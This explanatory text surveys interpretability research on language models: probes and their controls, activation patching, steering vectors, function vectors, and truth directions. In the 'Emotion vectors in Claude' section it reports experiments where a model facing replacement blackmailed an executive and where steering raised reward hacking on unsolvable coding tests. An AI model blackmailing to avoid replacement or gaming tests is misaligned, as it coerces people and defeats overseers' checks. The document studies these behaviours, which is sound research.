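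A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from before the spread of transformers, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe tags just as well, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 4.5 points instead of 26.0, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy.

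The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may make it easier to identify the word itself, which usually indicates the part of speech. When a comparison between layers reports only accuracy, the more accurate layer may likewise just make words easier to identify.

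*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random labels are more meaningful than they look. Its method, which prompts the model for the tags, scored 74.48% on a random-tag task. By that measure, it was the least selective of the methods compared, although another test suggested otherwise. The argument is partly convincing because a random tag depends only on the word, so any activation that identifies the word also determines the tag. A high score on the random-tag task may therefore be due to the activations as much as to the probe.

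A control is more useful if it preserves the particular shortcut a probe might take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will correct a failed answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks any other link between activations and labels. The real probes still beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

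Another comparison keeps the labels but replaces the trained model with an untrained one. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, and a probe can often undo enough of the scrambling to find the words relevant to the label. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. The paper recommends testing every probe against such a network. In its own tests, some apparent findings disappeared and others shrank substantially.

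Other findings hold up when compared with an untrained model. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout predicted the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections with an R² of 0.988. A readout from an untrained model with the same architecture reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so training accounted for about half of the score. The paper states that this readout does not show that the model uses the coordinates.

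### Readable but barely used

Even a selective probe that does better on the trained model than on an untrained one shows only that the property is readable. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted the property and checked whether the model still worked. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT to predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

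| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

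Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how accurately a probe could predict a property and how much removing it hurt the model's performance. For example, a probe could predict quite reliably whether a word starts a phrase, but removing that information did no harm.

This result is limited because the experiment altered the activations just before the word-prediction step, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The word to be predicted was also in BERT's input, which makes the task easy. When the experimenters masked that word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

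The third column gives evidence of how compact these properties are. Erasing information about part of speech, which has twelve classes, required removing 264 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. This is an upper limit, because the procedure may remove more dimensions than necessary. Still, the result shows that a probe's success does not guarantee that a property is confined to a few dimensions, even when the probe needs only one direction per class.

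### Why the middle layers matter

Probes at every layer show where a property becomes readable. These results are easier to interpret if we know what different layers do, and one way to find out is to disrupt them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped one layer or swapped two neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, then compared the predictions with the original models' on a million tokens of text.

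When layers away from the ends of the network were deleted or swapped, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without retraining. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that only the first layer was crucial.

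Lad and colleagues combined this with other measurements, some of them on Microsoft's Phi models, to propose four stages of processing.

| Stage | Proposed work | Supporting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the text's meaning | Probes improve, but the model makes little progress towards its final prediction |
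| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear about halfway and peak at around 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Clear away leftovers and settle the probabilities | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there, shows how close the model is to its final prediction. In the second stage, the result was still far from the final output. The middle layers may therefore matter because the model has gathered the context by then but has not yet selected the next word.

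A stretch of layers can be important even though deleting any one of them has little effect, partly because layers only add to the residual stream, so skipping one removes only its own contribution. Lad and colleagues also suspect that several layers do overlapping work. Their deletions intervene on whole layers, so they cannot show which features a layer writes. The evidence for a feature engineering stage comes largely from earlier probing and patching studies, including the place-and-time probes and the steering experiments on truth and sentiment. The stages therefore organise that evidence more than they independently confirm it. They also have blurred boundaries and describe averages over many tokens.

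Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested how useful each layer is for purposes other than predicting the next token. They used each layer's output as a summary of a text in 32 tasks, such as classifying, clustering and ranking texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the results slightly overstates the gain, but the pattern recurs across quite different architectures.

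Skean and colleagues propose compression as the explanation. For the matrix Z of a text's token activations, they calculate the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, scale them to sum to 1, and compute the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ of the scaled values pᵢ. The entropy is 0 if all the activations lie along one direction and log k if they spread evenly over k directions. In Pythia, it drops sharply in the middle layers, and the drop deepens during training. The researchers suggest that the middle layers discard local detail and keep what is generally useful.

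This part of the evidence is correlational. In Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues' measures of compression and stability rise and fall with task performance across layers, but nobody changed the compression to see whether performance followed. BERT is hard to reconcile with a causal role for compression, because it compresses much less and its intermediate layers still outperform its last. Skean and colleagues attribute the strong compression in middle layers to training a model to predict what comes next, since an image model trained this way also shows it and four image models trained differently do not. Only one image model in the comparison was trained this way, so other differences could be responsible. A simpler explanation for the weak final layer, which doesn't depend on compression, is that it specialises in choosing the next token.

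If the middle layers build features gradually, complicated features might appear in later layers than simple ones. Jin and colleagues tested this on nine datasets with nine models, ranging in size from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 14 billion. Probe accuracy on statements about which country a city is in rose sharply in fairly early layers and approached 100%. On StrategyQA, where questions require several unstated reasoning steps, accuracy did not reliably stay above 70% at any depth. Larger models tended to reach their best accuracy at a relatively earlier layer. Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire harder concepts in deeper layers.

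The data support a weaker claim. Jin and colleagues define "easy" partly by how early a probe succeeds, which builds some of the conclusion into the definition. They also ranked the datasets by how well three models answered the questions directly, and the two criteria sometimes give different results. Direct accuracy on the CommonClaim dataset was 65%, the second lowest of the nine datasets, yet probe accuracy on it settled in the early layers. On both reasoning datasets, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. Since the comparison uses accuracy rather than selectivity, part of the difference between layers may come from how easily a probe can identify particular words.

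Combining probes with interventions on the same task gives stronger evidence about the middle layers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) did this for spatial reasoning problems. Linear probes read the relevant variables best in intermediate layers, with a modest R² of up to 0.37–0.40, and much worse in the final layers. Patching activations in the middle layers reliably shifted the model's answers towards those implied by the substituted spatial information. But the features overlapped little between problems about relations, orientation and coordinates, so the model may not use a spatial representation that a probe finds in one kind of problem when it solves another.

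## Interventions: changing a feature and watching the output

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers change the activation while the model runs and see how this affects the output. Most of these experiments use patching, ablation or steering, which are much the same operation.

### How the experiments work

Activation patching needs two prompts that have the same number of tokens but differ in the feature. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, give the example of "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The experiment then has four steps:

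1. Run the model on the positive prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the negative prompt and record a number from the output, such as the score of "good" minus the score of "bad".
3. Run the negative prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and token.
4. Record the number again and see how far it has moved towards its value on the positive prompt.

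Researchers often report the result as a fraction, the normalised indirect effect:

effect = (patched − negative) / (positive − negative)

If the score difference is 3 on the positive prompt, −2 on the negative prompt and 0.5 after patching, the effect is 2.5/5 = 0.5, which means the patch has reproduced half of the natural difference between the two prompts.

Overwriting a whole activation says little about how compact a feature is. A more specific experiment changes only the reading along one direction v of length 1:

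h′ = h + (T − vᵀh)v

Here vᵀh is the current reading and T is the new one. Different choices of T give different experiments.

| Experiment | New reading T | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patching along v | The reading from the other prompt | Whether v can carry the difference between the prompts |
| Ablation of v | 0, or the average reading over a dataset | Whether the output depends on v |
| Steering to a fixed value | Any value the experimenter picks | Whether v can control the output |

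For ablation, setting the feature to its average value is often safer than setting it to 0, because the model may never produce a value of 0. Steering more often adds a fixed multiple of the feature direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, rather than setting the feature to a target value. The addition is usually made at every token the model generates.

Any large enough change to an activation changes the output, so these experiments need a comparison with a change of the same size along a random direction. The size is easy to get wrong in patching, because two activations in 4,096 dimensions typically differ along a random direction by only about 1/64 of the distance between them. Patching along that direction hardly changes the activation, so it is unlikely to change the output.

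Experimenters also need to test prompts unrelated to the feature to see what else the direction affects, and they need to check that the text is still fluent. If the model gets stuck repeating one phrase, it no longer gives its old answer, and an automatic scorer may count that as a success.

### Carrying a task in one vector

Language models can pick up a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model will usually continue with "slow", although the prompt doesn't name the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the activations that carries information about the task from the examples to the answer.

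In "Function Vectors in Large Language Models", Todd et al. studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples in the prompts and replaced one head's output at a time with its saved average. If this raised the probability of the correct answer, the head was presumably carrying information about the task. They took the ten heads with the largest effect across all tasks and, for each task, added up those heads' average outputs to get the task's function vector.

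To test the vector, they added it at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating into French.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
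| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These tests include only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples, so the percentages measure how much of that ability the vector restores. With the vector but no examples, accuracy on 34 other tasks was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

Adding a random vector could hardly produce the right antonym for each new word, so the effect is clearly specific to the task. It also occurs in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J never produced the antonym of x without the antonym vector, but did so 61.1% of the time with it. The vector even worked after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where an antonym is wrong, raising the rate from 2.4% to 52.7%. This is strong evidence that the vector controls the output, but it also means that the vector can override the meaning of the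 prompt. The French vector also had a side effect: the model sometimes continued in French after translating the word.

Todd and colleagues tested whether the vector only makes likely answers more probable, for example by promoting the names of capital cities. They applied the unembedding to the vector and then constructed a new vector that promotes the same top 100 tokens. For capitalising words, the new vector reached 5.7% accuracy, against 70.5% for the original. For naming capital cities, it reached 58.1%, against 83.2%, so promoting likely answers seems to explain part of the effect on that task.

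The original vectors also stopped working when added in late layers. This suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers that follow rather than containing the answer. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) summarizes this line of work, noting that function vectors tend to emerge in the middle layers and hold up when the prompt changes.

Some of the vectors can be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item in a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result made GPT-J name the capital of the last item 60% of the time, compared with 15% for the vector extracted for this task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The method does not work for every task. For translating the last item into French, it reached only 6%, compared with 45% for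 ten examples.

### A direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues studied a simpler feature, whether a text is positive or negative. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words, and used five methods to derive a direction from the activations at the adjective. The resulting directions were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 in the first layer of GPT-2. Unlike the other four methods, distributed alignment search trains the direction so that patching along it changes the output as much as possible.

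They then patched along each direction in Pythia-1.4b, using new adjectives in the template and 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews. The table gives the best result across layers for three of the methods.

| Direction | Template: share of score difference | Template: outputs flipped | Reviews: share of score difference | Reviews: outputs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
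| Linear probe | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A direction learned from a handful of adjectives could therefore reverse more than half of the model's sentiment classifications on real reviews. The trained direction worked much better on these reviews than the other two, and it isn't clear why. It may be a better estimate of the sentiment direction, or it may change the output in a way that has little to do with how the model normally processes sentiment.

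When the search could use two or three dimensions, it did worse on real reviews (49.0% and 39.4% flipped) but about as well on the template. An extra dimension shouldn't hurt, so the search was probably fitting quirks of the template. We therefore can't conclude much from this comparison about how many dimensions sentiment needs.

In an ablation experiment on Pythia-2.8b, Tigges and colleagues started with reviews that the model classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

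Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark after it. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average one lowered accuracy by 19 points. Almost everything the commas contributed to this task therefore seems to lie along one direction, which is unusually direct evidence that a feature is compact.

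Sentiment in general may not be a single direction. Tigges and colleagues ask whether they found a universal sentiment direction or just the main component of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates this question by comparing pairs of texts that describe the same event positively and negatively, to see whether the difference between them changes with how the sentiment is used. The same question applies to refusal, which researchers have also tied to a single direction.

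### Emotion vectors in Claude

The experiments so far measured single words. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) examines whether such directions also affect how Anthropic's commercial assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves over a long task.

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels the emotion but the text never uses the word or a direct synonym. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations over the tokens of each story, starting at the 50th, and then over all stories for that emotion. They subtracted the average over all emotions, then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect something other than emotion. They stress that the vectors represent concepts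 of emotions and don't imply that the model feels anything.

In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the experimenters converted its preferences into chess-style Elo ratings. They then steered with emotion vectors on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between the activities' ratings and their readings along a vector predicted the effect of steering with that vector (r = 0.85).

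The vectors added in this experiment were large, about half the typical length of an activation. At the same strength, the "blissful" vector made the model write about spreading happiness and creating wonderful memories when it was asked to describe defrauding elderly people. Some of the change in ratings may therefore have occurred because the model was no longer responding to the activity itself.

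Much weaker steering was enough to change the model's behaviour in the experiments on misbehaviour. In one test, the model acts as a company's email assistant and discovers that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised this to 72%, while subtracting it, or adding "calm", lowered it to 0%. The test used an earlier version of the model because the released version too often recognises the scenario as a test.

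The vectors also affected reward hacking, which here means passing a program's tests without solving the problem. On seven coding tasks that have no legitimate solution, the rate rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector at −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1.

Other emotion vectors are a useful comparison, perhaps a better one than random directions. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect of "desperate" isn't explained just by negative emotion or by adding any vector at all. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At high strengths, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with, so the lower blackmail rate doesn't mean that anger made it behave better.

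Sofroniew and colleagues also checked that the vectors didn't just encode the plots of the stories. When they steered the model and asked "What just happened?", it still answered that the conversation had only begun. This suggests that the vectors don't carry the plots, but one question isn't enough to show that steering leaves the model's other abilities intact.

### Good separation, poor control

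The correlations in the emotion experiment predicted the effects of steering, but reading and control are not always so closely related. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, found by studying conflicts between the user and the system prompt, in which a developer sets rules. For example, the system prompt might ask for JSON (a structured data format) while the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only about 10% of such conflicts.

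Linear probes could still predict which side would win from the last token of the prompt. The best reached an accuracy of 0.97, but a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 0.80. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted directions with three standard methods, and all three separated the outcomes. The directions were quite different, since the average cosine for each pair, ignoring sign, was between 0.02 and 0.30.

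The steering experiments used four conflicts between instructions, placed each instruction in the system prompt in turn, and generated 768 responses per setting. One program checked which instruction each response had followed, and another filtered out broken text. The filter was essential because in one setting the model appeared to follow the system prompt 27.6% of the time, but 98.3% of its responses were repetition loops. The results below count only intact responses.

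| Direction added at layer 12 | Share following the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.132 |
| The direction that separates the outcomes best | 0.156 |
| A probe trained on one of the four conflicts (strength 5) | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four probes (strength 5) | 0.395 |
| Average of the four probes (strength 7) | 0.530 |

Pushing activations along the best-separating direction barely controlled the output and also caused refusals and repetition. A small example shows how the control can be so weak. Suppose the means of two groups of activations differ by 2 on coordinate 1, where each group has a standard deviation of 2, and by 0.4 on coordinate 2, where the standard deviation is only 0.1. Coordinate 2 separates the groups much better. Dividing each difference by the variance gives the best-separating direction, (2/4, 0.4/0.01) = (0.5, 40), which points almost entirely along coordinate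 2. If later layers use only coordinate 1, a push of length 2 in that direction changes the value they use by only 0.025.

A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that its direction will control the output. But the experiment doesn't provide a simple alternative rule for choosing a direction. The direction that steered best was itself an average of probes, and a single probe trained on all four conflicts together steered less well, even though it pointed in nearly the same direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute the weaker steering to the conflicts with the largest differences dominating the joint probe.

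It is also unclear whether the winning direction means "follow the system prompt". It raised compliance above 0.65 in six of the eight combinations of conflict and assignment, but had almost no effect in one assignment of the JSON conflict and one assignment of the conflict between past and present tense. A direction that simply favoured one format and one tense would produce the same results in these two conflicts. The other two conflicts better support the system-prompt interpretation, because the direction worked there whichever instruction was in the system prompt. All of these results come from one model.

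### Inputs and layers where steering fails

Uneven results like these are common. Gao and colleagues' cylindrical account offers an explanation but can't predict which inputs a vector will fail on, so experimenters still have to test each vector on many inputs. An average over those inputs can easily hide a group on which the vector does nothing.

The best layer to intervene on seems more predictable. Function vectors worked best in the early-middle layers, and the sentiment direction transferred best to real reviews near the middle. In Claude, readings along "blissful" and "hostile" correlated with preferences about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. In Llama, the most accurate probe of the conflicts was at layer 26 of 32, but the best reported steering result came from layer 12.

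Steering can fail at a layer where a probe detects the feature accurately. This is probably because steering works only if later blocks use the direction, whereas a probe can still detect a feature in the residual stream long after the last block that uses it. Patching each layer in turn on a small set of prompts is therefore a better guide to where steering will work than probe accuracy. The final score should come from different prompts, because picking the best of 32 layers and scoring it on the same prompts would overstate the effect.

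### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Distributed alignment search chooses a direction by its effect on the output. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a direction can have the expected effect without carrying the feature, so the search can choose the wrong direction.

The argument needs two coordinates. The first is disconnected, meaning that it differs between positive and negative texts but later layers don't use it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every normal text but later layers would respond if it weren't. The model handles sentiment elsewhere. In these two coordinates, positive texts have the activation (1, 0) and negative ones (−1, 0).

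The direction halfway between the two coordinates is v = (0.71, 0.71). The reading along v is 0.71 for positive texts and −0.71 for negative ones, so v looks like a sentiment direction. To patch a negative text, we raise its reading by 1.41, which changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The dormant coordinate is now 1, so later layers respond and the output can flip to positive through a pathway that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

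Ablation doesn't expose the problem. Removing v from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also disturbs the dormant coordinate. Such combinations are possible in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, each feed-forward block compresses 14,336 numbers into 4,096, so at least 10,240 dimensions of the wider activation have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion in language models on two tasks, recalling facts and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In one case from the second task, they also showed that patching a subspace gave the right explanation.

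Wu, Geiger and colleagues, whose group had developed distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. A test based on it could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and Geiger's group attributed the illusions found in practice to how the experimenters had trained and evaluated the directions. The objection matters for a strict test, because part of a genuine feature direction may well be disconnected. The two-coordinate example still holds, and a flipped output alone isn't enough to distinguish that case from a genuine one.

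Several checks can show whether a patch works through a dormant pathway. Patching both coordinates at once turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and has no effect, because the dormant coordinate stays at 0. If patching a single direction has an effect that patching the entire activation does not, the patch probably works through a dormant pathway. Experimenters can also patch the connected and disconnected parts of a direction separately, and check whether the patched activations resemble any that the model produces on real text.

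A simpler safeguard is to use a direction that wasn't trained to change the output. In the example, the difference in means is (2, 0), with nothing along the dormant coordinate because that coordinate never differs between the groups. Patching along the difference in means would correctly have no effect. In the sentiment results, the difference in means flipped 17.4% of the real reviews and the trained direction flipped 53.5%. This illusion can't easily explain the 17.4%, but it could account for some of the gap. The emotion vectors are also differences between averages, which protects them from this error, but they could still pick up other properties that the stories for one emotion happen to share.

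## The Geometry of Truth: three kinds of evidence on one feature

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied one feature, truth, in three ways. They plotted the activations of true and false statements, trained probes on some kinds of statement and tested them on others, and pushed activations along the probes' directions to change the model's answers. They were responding to a dispute about whether earlier probes had detected truth or only something that usually goes with it.

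### The first truth probes

The dispute began with a probe that needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". Exactly one of the two is right. The probe gives them probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

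L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

A probe can also reach zero loss without detecting truth, by returning 1 for every "Yes" and 0 for every "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and did the same for "No".

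Over ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the experimenters put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the activations can contain the right answer when the output is wrong. However, the probe reached just 61.7% on GPT-J, the only model tested with the same general design as Llama.

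Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, did use labelled data. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and inventions, trained a classifier with three hidden layers on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b at its best layer and 83% for Llama-2-7b at its middle layer. OPT's own answers, when prompted with a few examples, were barely better than guessing. The classifier fitted 86.4% of its training data with the real labels but only 62.5% with shuffled labels, so it wasn't simply memorising.

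They also argued that a sentence's probability is a poor guide to its truth. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first is shorter and people write it often. The classifier scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.62.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to change a model's output. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. While the model generated its answers, they added a vector to the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes, and they compared several ways of choosing the vector's direction. The score below is the share of answers that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative.

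| Direction added | Score on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Found by Burns and colleagues' method | 33.4% |
| Weights of the linear probe | 34.8% |
| Mean of true answers minus mean of false answers | 42.3% |

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the difference in means raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This is decent evidence of a causal direction, but it isn't clear that the direction represents truth. Stronger pushes made the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which is scored as truthful, and the same vectors improved accuracy on three other benchmarks by only 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

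In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) then tested the first two methods on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on LLaMA-30B. Trained on affirmative statements about other topics, the classifiers labelled 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. A classifier that ignored "not" would score about 18%, so these seem to have relied partly on whether the subject and the rest of the sentence belong together. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53% to 60%.

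The unsupervised probe did no better, at 50% to 57%. At the last layer it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. This probe had a hidden layer, so it could pick up differences that remain after the averages are equal. But Levinstein and Herrmann report that other variants failed too.

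Their more general objection is harder to answer with a better probe. On a dataset of ordinary facts, "true" gives the same labels as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed", so training with labels can't distinguish them. Training for consistency doesn't help much either. People who believe a statement don't usually believe its negation, so a probe for common belief also gets a consistency loss near zero.

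### Statements that separate truth from probability

Marks and Tegmark responded by choosing the statements more carefully. They limited truth to the factual accuracy of simple, uncontroversial statements about facts the models have very probably learned. Each dataset has its own topic and structure, and all its statements follow one template, so little varies within a dataset apart from the statements' truth.

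| Dataset | Content |
|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine." |
| Translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." |
| Negated cities and translations | The same templates with "not" |
| Comparisons | One number "is larger than" or "is smaller than" another |
| Combined statements | Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" |
| Uncurated statements | Three messier collections adapted from earlier work |
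| Likely | Non-factual text with a probable or an improbable last token |

The choice of statements matters because a probe can learn any pattern that separates the true ones from the false ones. The false city statements name each country about as often as the true ones do. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might be true more often than others, and a probe could score well by recognising the word "China".

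Negated statements help separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gives it is therefore 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. A probe that only detects probable text should do well on the affirmative statements and badly on the negated ones.

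The "likely" dataset also tests the same alternative. It contains 10,000 passages that LLaMA-13B wrote, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. None of the passages states a fact, so a direction trained on them should represent probability and not truth.

### Locating the activations

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find which activations to study. Their prompt contained two statements already labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the last statement true. They patched activations from the Toronto version into the Chicago version, one layer and token at a time, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE).

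In Llama-2-13B, three groups of activations had a large effect. The first is at the city's name and probably represents the city, so copying it makes the later layers process a different statement. The second contains the model's answer, since applying the unembedding to it gives tokens such as "TRUE". The third is between these two, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark suggested that it represents whether the statement is true. This location is plausible because models also summarize the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark that follows it.

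Patching can't confirm the suggestion, because copying a whole activation at the full stop could equally transfer the name of the city, which later layers would then compare with the country. The location also varies with the model. Llama-2-70B showed the same pattern for city statements but not for translations.

### What the plots show

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. A plot of the top two directions shows the largest differences between statements, and the method uses no information about which statements are true. Marks and Tegmark gave the 13B model each statement on its own, without asking whether it was true, and applied the method to the layer 15 activations at the full stop.

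In plots of the 13B and 70B models' activations, true and false statements from the curated datasets formed visibly separate groups. This is some evidence that the models represent truth linearly even when the prompt doesn't ask whether a statement is true. The datasets were designed so that little besides truth could vary, so the result doesn't show that truth is one of the main things a model represents. When the activations were taken at the last word instead of the full stop, statements sometimes grouped by that word, whether or not they were true.

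If the model has one truth direction, true and false statements in different datasets should also separate along the same line. They often did, and the first component of the city statements separated true from false in several other datasets, including uncurated ones. But "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model, although they separated in the same direction in the 70B model. In the 13B model, city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and in the same direction later.

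Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature, such as how closely two words are associated. A close association, like the one between "Beijing" and "China", correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. To see how this produces all three patterns, suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures truth and the second measures association.

| Stronger feature | Cities: true minus false | Negated cities: true minus false | Cosine between them |
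|---|---|---|---|
| Association | (0.2, 2) | (0.2, −2) | −0.98 |
| Neither | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| Truth | (2, 0.2) | (2, −0.2) | 0.98 |

So a right angle between two datasets doesn't mean the model has two separate kinds of truth. The example also shows why negations are useful training data. If we pool the two datasets, the association parts cancel, and the difference between true and false lies entirely along the truth coordinate.

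### Why logistic regression can miss the direction

The difference-in-means direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

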